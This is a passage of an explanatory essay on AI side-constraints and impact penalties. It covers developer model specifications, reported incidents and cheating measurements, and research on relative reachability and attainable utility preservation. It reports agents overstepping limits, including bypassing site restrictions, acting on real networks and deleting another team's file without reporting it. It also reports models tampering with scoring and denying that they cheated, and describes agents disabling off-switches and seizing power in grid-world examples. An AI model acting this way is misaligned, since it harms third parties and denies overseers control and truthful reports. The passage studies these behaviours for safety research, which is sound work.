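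These are side-constraints in Nozick's sense. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it has no duty to prevent every such attack. For the sake of predictability, Askell and Carlsmith accept the uncomfortable consequence that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even to stop someone else's much more dangerous attack. This is the case of the bystander and the two machines, with oversight in the bystander's place. Askell and Carlsmith also note that Claude can always comply with every hard constraint at once by refusing to act.

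Claude's hard constraints handle uncertainty with something like Jackson and Smith's threshold. A constraint applies when Claude knows that an act falls into a forbidden category or thinks it "quite likely". Less clear cases are left to judgement, so Claude could unknowingly contribute to a pandemic without breaking a constraint. This prevents remote risks from paralysing Claude, but it also means that the constraints do not limit the total risk from millions of small decisions.

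The document also guards against clever arguments. If Claude finds itself reasoning towards helping someone gain outsized power, it should treat this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it or that something has gone wrong with it. An AI that followed this advice would be less likely to look for gaps in its own rules.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that each instruction has a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with more authority. If a user asks for help making a bomb, for example, OpenAI wants the model to put its hard safety boundaries first.

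OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Both companies now set a few firm limits and leave their models a great deal of discretion within them.

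An AI that followed the spirit of the rule would reject the factory's groundwater plan as well as the plan to drain the reservoir. To do that, it must understand the rule's purpose and aim to serve it. An indifferent maximiser would understand the purpose but have no reason to serve it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reported that some acquaintances thought training an AI to have long-term goals makes it more likely to decide that it must escape human control for the greater good, even if it also has hard constraints. They considered it safer to train models simply to follow instructions. A model with no goals beyond its current task does have less to gain by breaking a rule. But it may also have fewer reasons of its own to refuse a terrible order, in which case only its hard constraints would stop it from obeying.

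### How well current models keep to restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which Claude acted improperly on real websites or systems. It ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. It has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

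In a more serious case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

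Mythos 5 may have thought that everything it could reach was part of the simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation on an earlier set of incidents by changing the record of one run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. In all of those earlier incidents, however, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they were given. They did not hide what they had done, and sometimes they tried to stop.

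These models broke ordinary task restrictions, and nothing in the reports suggests that they broke a hard constraint. The incidents are still relevant to side-constraints because the models treated a restriction as an obstacle to their goal.

The security company Gray Swan measures this more systematically. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated to complete a task. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, completing a task in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

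| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences suggest that developers have a good deal of influence over how well their models keep to rules. But even an agent that cheated independently on 0.8% of its tasks, the lowest rate, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be more than 98%. Real work may offer fewer temptations to cheat than scenarios designed to look for cheating.

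Other measurements vary widely with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Most responses probably involve no restriction worth circumventing. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100,000 cases in a billion responses.

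Stating a rule explicitly helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under these instructions, and four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from one kind of shortcut to another, much as one would expect from the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy.

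Training may be part of the cause. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and found that the rate of taking them ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3 and linked the shortcuts to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that breaks a rule and succeeds earns more reward than one that keeps the rule and fails.

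People cannot always find out about an AI's violations by asking it. In 2026, the UK institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model is under the most pressure to break a rule when it cannot reach its goal otherwise. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models, all now superseded, in 24 scenarios. When a task was impossible, the models could have complied by reporting failure, but they often cheated even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and they often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. GPT-5-mini cheated consistently once the task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

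## Penalties for changing the world too much

An impact penalty lowers an AI's score for any large change to the world, so unlike a side-constraint, it also covers things its designers did not think to name. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that this should help people because the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule that an AI should leave every unmentioned attribute alone is the strictest version of the same idea.

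### The general form

An agent with an impact penalty maximises

reward − *λ* × impact

The designers of an impact penalty must choose a baseline, which is the state or course of events they compare the actual world with; a measure of change, which turns the difference into a number; and a weight *λ*, which sets how much reward each unit of impact cancels. The formula has the same form as a divergence penalty, but it compares states of the world instead of patterns of behaviour.

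In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues explain why they prefer a penalty to a fixed limit. A robot crossing a room should not break a vase it could walk around, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however large the reward. A penalty can deter the robot from breaking the vase to save a few seconds and still let it make the omelette if the reward is large enough.

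A large enough gain would outweigh the penalty, so *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) combines the penalty with a bounded goal. It chooses a bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and it sets no upper limit on the penalty.

### Three measures of change

Every act rearranges countless atoms, and the effects spread. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and a different candidate wins. They would not count the breakfast as high-impact, because the AI could not have predicted the result. A useful measure of impact has to count predictable changes that matter and ignore the rest.

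Their own baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To give that world some probability, they send the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one complete set of values for these facts, then

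impact = max over *V* of |P(*V* | AI on) − P(*V* | AI off)|

The AI estimates the probabilities, so nobody has to measure the facts. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without changing some of those probabilities.

Taken literally, this formula can miss a disaster. Suppose a million combinations of facts are equally likely with the AI off, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it on. The AI has changed the world completely, but the probability of any one combination has changed by at most one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work as well. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), avoids the problem by measuring how far the facts themselves move from the baseline.

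Krakovna and colleagues look instead at what an agent can no longer bring about. Let *R*(*s*; *x*) be the reachability of state *x* from state *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, shrinks with the number of steps the agent needs, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With *s*′ as the baseline state and *S* as the set of all states, relative reachability is

impact = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

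This is the average loss of reachability. Gains count as zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which considers how well the agent could pursue other goals. Designers give the agent *N* auxiliary goals that it does not have to pursue. If *Q_i*(*s*, *a*) is the best score it could get on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

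impact = (1/*N*) × Σ |*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)|

The auxiliary goals can be random because one side effect can interfere with many goals. Breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with every goal that requires the machine. An agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the one its designers intended, even if that goal is not among them.

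The penalty applies to gains in ability as much as to losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, which would leave its designers unable to correct it.

### A crate in a corridor

A very small grid-world, a corridor of four squares, shows how the measures differ. The agent starts on square 1, and a crate is on square 2. The agent can walk in either direction and push the crate to the right, but it cannot pull the crate or get past it. It gets a reward of 1 if it ends on square 2 and 1.2 if it ends on square 3.

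The agent and crate can form six arrangements: one with the crate on square 2, two with it on square 3, and three with it on square 4. All six are possible at the start. After one push, the agent can never restore the original arrangement, so five remain. After two pushes, the crate is stuck at the end, so three remain.

For simplicity, suppose that a state's reachability is 1 if the agent can reach it and 0 otherwise, and that the baseline is the starting state. A cruder measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline.

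| Plan | Reward | Arrangements lost | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Push twice | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

With relative reachability, pushing once scores 1 − *λ*/6 and pushing twice scores 1.2 − *λ*/2. The agent pushes twice if *λ* is below 0.6, once if *λ* is between 0.6 and 6, and not at all if *λ* is above 6. Over a wide range of weights, then, it does something useful and leaves the crate movable.

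With unreachability as the penalty, pushing once scores 1 − *λ* and pushing twice scores 1.2 − *λ*, so pushing twice is always better. The agent pushes twice and jams the crate if *λ* is below 1.2, and stays still if *λ* is above 1.2. No value of *λ* makes it push only once, because the measure gives a small irreversible change the same penalty as a large one. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

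To apply attainable utility preservation, take six auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still form a particular arrangement. Each plan then has the same impact as under relative reachability. Now suppose the crate starts on square 4 and the agent finds a hook that lets it pull the crate, making three more arrangements possible. Relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, but attainable utility preservation gives 3/6, or 1/2, because it penalizes the agent's gain in power.

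### What the agent compares the world with

Nothing in the corridor moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state is a sensible baseline. In a world where things change without the agent, that baseline can lead an otherwise harmless agent to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid-world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it disturbs the dish. But once the diner has eaten, the starting state can't be reached again, so an agent penalized for lost reachability takes the sushi off the belt. A powerful AI with the same baseline would have a reason to stop people from eating, building or having children.

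An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, since the diner eats in that world too. But the agent may then undo its own good results. In another of the grid-worlds, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, an AI that had cured people of a deadly disease would score better if they then died.

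It is sometimes good for an AI to undo changes it has made. Naiff and Goel note that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards. They think reversing old changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

The usual fix is a stepwise baseline, which compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. But comparing only the next moment misses delayed harm, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact. The agent therefore has to predict what would follow from its act and from doing nothing, and compare the two futures.

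Turner and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In their example, an agent's only auxiliary goal is worth 1 for every step it stays switched on, and it values each step 0.4% less than the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250. It is about to be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. It can get 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step first, so disabling it now appears to have an impact of only 1. If the agent instead compares the two futures after several idle steps, it is on in one and off in the other, and the impact is about 250.

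Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for measuring impact. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee over the seats adds no impact, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but designers would have to find one for each task.

This fault could be fatal after a takeover. If an AI's trucks delivered everyone's food, the baseline would already include the deaths from stopping them, so the penalty would give the AI no reason to keep the trucks running. A world where nobody switched the AI on is a much better baseline for people, because they still have their farms.

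### The grid-world and SafeLife experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on simple learning agents, averaging the results over 20 runs. Each agent practised for 9,000 episodes while it gradually stopped exploring, then played 1,000 more. The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the best one. They scored the agents on a scale from 0 (unwanted behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). The table gives the results for relative reachability with a discount for distant states. The third world contains a box that the agent can push aside or jam in a corner.

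| Grid-world | Score with no penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | 0.98 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent with no penalty did fairly well in the sushi and vase worlds, where a badly chosen penalty caused the problem it was meant to prevent. Penalizing unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline, as it does in the corridor.

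Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid-worlds, where an agent could jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation produced the best outcome in all five when it used 30 random auxiliary goals, a stepwise baseline and a model for predicting the future. An agent with no penalty produced the best outcome only in the vase and pallet worlds. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in the vase and off-switch worlds.

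The off-switch test was the hardest, because the agent had to accept shutdown and lose its reward. Two versions of attainable utility preservation failed it, one that penalised only losses of ability and one that could not predict delayed effects. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, which supports the central idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

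These worlds had only dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent can disturb a fragile pattern just by walking near it. At the time, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research to work in large, changing environments.

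*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted the method to SafeLife. The agent earned points for building patterns or removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the green cells already there, and the researchers counted damage to them as side effects. They used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a small neural network trained to summarise what the agent saw while it moved at random. The table compares the result with the same training without a penalty.

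| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, often led to fewer side effects in the worlds that stayed still. But it also reduced the agent's reward, and when new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned none. Attainable utility preservation penalized the agent only a little for moving crates, because the agent could put them back.

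These were strong results for 2020, though the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. It also isn't clear why the method worked. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, whereas more goals had helped in the small grid-worlds. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans wrote in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that the early results were promising for some kinds of side effect, but that important challenges remained.

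### Helpers, many small acts and the weight

Attainable utility preservation discourages an agent from gaining power, but the formula covers only the agent's own power. Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's argument that an agent could build a helper and let it gain power instead. This works if the agent does not control the helper once the helper starts to act, since the helper's abilities would otherwise count as the agent's. The agent might also persuade a person to act for it.

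An agent can't use a helper to get around a penalty on losing its own abilities, because anything the helper destroys is lost to the agent too. But a penalty on losses alone lets the agent become powerful, and a powerful enough agent can do enormous damage and still be able to reach almost any state. The natural fix is to measure facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities. If a helper drains a reservoir, the water level falls just as far as if the agent had drained it.

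Small impacts can also add up. Suppose 1,000 AIs each pump 0.1% of a town's reservoir. Each compares the result with a world in which it alone was never switched on and finds a difference of only 0.1%, but together they empty the reservoir. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making every AI indifferent to whether the others exist. That would stop AIs from dividing a large plan among themselves, but each AI in this example would still pump its 0.1%. The designers would need to set one budget for all 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein call their repair a patch, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.

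The penalty's weight, *λ*, is also hard to set safely. A cautious designer might start with a very large *λ*, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the designer might lower it a million times with no effect, and then make the AI dangerous with the next step. Naiff and Goel add that the designer might not notice the danger, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that people do not.

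In both sets of experiments, the agent stopped pursuing its goal when the penalty's weight was too high. In the grid-worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. They scaled the penalty so that this loss counted as an impact of 1. Reaching a goal with a reward of 1 was therefore worth 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty's weight. That came to 0.33 at their usual weight of 0.67, and no agent with a weight above 1 ever reached the goal. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

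The AI also calculates its impact from its own model of the world, which will contain mistakes. An AI that could alter that model would have a reason to make itself believe that its impact was low. Naiff and Goel found little research on this in 2023, although they consider it as important as choosing a baseline or a measure.

### An AI that could consume everything

Suppose the AI in the 100-unit world scores one point for each unit it takes and loses *λ* points per unit as a penalty. Because the reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to the units taken, the AI takes all 100 units if *λ* is below 1 and none if *λ* is above 1.

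Now suppose the goal is fully met at 60 units and *λ* is 0.5. The AI scores 60 − 30 = 30 with 60 units and 60 − 30.5 = 29.5 with 61, so it stops at 60. The penalty gives it a reason to prefer 60 units to 100, which a satisficer lacks.

People still have no special protection, because their unit counts the same as any other and might be among the 60. If the penalty for taking it were even slightly higher, the AI would choose 60 of the other 99. So the measure has to reflect what matters to people. Naiff and Goel give another of Armstrong's examples, in which an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly to one side, and over a billion years this noticeably shifts the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by how much mass moves and how far, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

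The main measures would treat the loss of people's habitat, and a great benefit to people, quite differently.

| Measure | Destroying people's habitat | Curing a common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Many facts about the world | Large, if the facts describe the habitat | Also large |
| Relative reachability | Large, unless the AI could rebuild the habitat | Small, unless the cure rules out other futures |
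| Attainable utility preservation | Depends on how it changes the AI's own abilities | Depends on the same thing |

A penalty based on billions of well-chosen facts would cover the end of farming, cities and weather. It would cover the end of a disease too, because the formula doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest checking whether the AI makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions, including ones close to what people value. That would rule out the orbit mistake, but a cure would still count as a large impact.

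Relative reachability penalizes helpful actions less, because saving lives usually leaves more futures open than it closes. But it can fail to restrain a very capable AI. If the AI kept a complete record of the Earth and could rebuild it, a world full of living people would still be reachable after the AI had killed everyone. The penalty for killing them could then be close to zero, provided that states don't count as less reachable when they take longer to reach.

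Attainable utility preservation is much better suited to preventing an AI takeover than to protecting people after one. It would strongly discourage an AI from enclosing the Sun, even if nobody lived on Earth, because the extra energy would help with almost any auxiliary goal. But if an AI already had the rest of the Sun's light, the half a billionth that reaches the Earth would hardly change what it could do, so taking it would incur almost no penalty. The stepwise baseline would make this worse, because it compares each action with doing nothing for a moment, and an AI that does nothing for a moment keeps all the power it has already seized.

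### When a rescue counts as damage

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested what a penalty does when helping someone requires breaking something. They based their grid-world on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.01 for each step, and earned nothing for a rescue. The penalty followed attainable utility preservation but counted only losses of ability.

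Some agents also had an empathy term, for which they estimated how an act would change the other person's prospects. They based this estimate on what they had learned from their own experience, including being trapped in a vat. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent freed the trapped person.

| Training | Vat on the agent's path | Vat off its path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98.7% | 0% |
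| Reward and penalty | 0.3% | 0% |
| Reward and empathy | 100% | 99.8% |
| Reward, penalty and empathy | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The agent with no penalty freed people only by accident, when it smashed a vat to take a shortcut. The penalty stopped these accidental rescues without leading to deliberate ones. The empathy term led to rescues in both settings, but the penalty was still needed to protect the vats. When nobody was trapped, the agent with only the empathy term left less than 1% of the vats intact, compared with 99.2% for the agent with both the empathy term and the penalty.

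This was a tiny world with a single obvious way to help, but the result follows from how the measure works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had noted in 2016 that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. To distinguish those side effects from others, an agent needs some information about what people want, and it must care about people at least a little to act on that information.

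### Whether a low-impact agent could be useful

Naiff and Goel quote Yudkowsky's extreme version of the problem, which is to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. Making such strawberries would take technology far beyond anything people have. An AI that could do it on request and leave the rest of the world alone would be powerful, controllable and safe.

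Penalizing an AI for its impact is difficult because, as Armstrong and Levinstein observe, news of anything remarkable it does might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. An AI able to predict those effects would count them as impact, so there might be no penalty weight that would let it do the task but stop it from doing anything dangerous. Often the impact is also the purpose of the task. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth and people asked a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it, the AI would refuse, because saving the world would have an enormous impact.

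Several proposals would allow an AI to have a chosen impact despite the penalty. The simplest exempts the AI's message from the penalty. The AI still cannot seize factories to make its advice come true, but nothing limits how the advice might affect the people who read it.

A more careful version exempts only success that could have happened without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 shares, and a random choice replaces it if it is off. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether their share did best. The penalty compares the world in which the AI picked the winner with the world in which the random choice did. A random choice wins one time in 1,000, so the second world is unlikely but otherwise ordinary, and the AI has to keep the first world similar to it. The AI can therefore make a good outcome more likely without being free to bring about a strange one. This suits choices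 among options that people already have, but not inventions they could never have reached by chance.

One proposal for the asteroid uses two AIs. Alice calculates one coordinate for the laser and Bob calculates the other. Each considers only what would happen if the other were off. In that case the laser would miss without a second coordinate, so giving a correct coordinate would have almost no impact. Both give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the two can see each other. A robot that planned as if its partner were off, while watching its partner work, might do almost anything.

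Each of these methods requires people to describe in advance the good outcomes they want. That is easier than listing every harm they want to avoid, so a low-impact AI could probably do many well-defined jobs. But it would be bad at protecting people from threats, because an AI that will not deflect an asteroid unless its designers have made special arrangements will not stop a rival AI from taking over either.

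Naiff and Goel give reasons to think that impact is nevertheless easier to teach than human values as a whole. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a large change. Designers can also count an act's impact as large if anyone affected considers it large, because overestimating impact makes an AI less useful but not more dangerous.

### Beyond grid-worlds

By 2025 the original measures were still largely confined to simple environments. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argued that they cannot serve as a basis for regulating advanced agents, because they require someone to define and observe the state of the environment. When an agent works across the open internet, its environment has no clearly defined state to observe. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had tested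 attainable utility preservation where the agent could observe only part of its world. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision, since people can at least observe the actions.

Researchers now apply the older idea to language-model agents in simpler forms. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each software tool by whether it only calculates, only reads data, changes data in a way that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because nobody can make the recipients forget it. An agent is supposed to propose any irreversible act and wait for the user to agree before doing it.

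Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a general measure of impact with labels that people write in advance. They trained small open models on examples of the right behaviour. The models learned to ask before using irreversible tools from their training, but this behaviour carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the unfamiliar tools' descriptions helped only a little.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for favours that harm a third party. Pairs of language-model agents running GPT-6-Luna worked on separate tasks in a shared collection of software. One agent often needed a change to a file that the other controlled, and the other could make it as a favour. The obvious change broke an absent team's service, though a safe alternative always existed. Over 200 tasks, the penalty cut the share of favours that harmed the absent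 team from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced favours overall, from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%, and the agents that needed help completed fewer of their tasks.

The researchers also tried telling the agents what their earlier changes had broken, without penalizing them. One version listed the files the agents had edited before an error appeared, and the other identified the change that caused the error. The percentages convert into the following numbers of favours.

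| Condition | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty nor feedback | 34 | 43.5 |
| Penalty | 17 | 53.5 |
| List of edited files | 21 | 61.5 |
| Cause of the error | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and harmless ones became more common even though the total number of favours fell. Feedback about the cause prevented nearly as much harm and led to many more harmless favours. These agents apparently did less damage once they knew about it, but feedback would not have this effect on an AI that already understood the consequences and gave them no weight.

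The penalty in this experiment was also much easier to define than a general measure of impact. Choudhury and colleagues already knew which team might suffer and had written tests that showed when its service broke. An AI free to act throughout the Solar System could do harm that nobody had written a test for.
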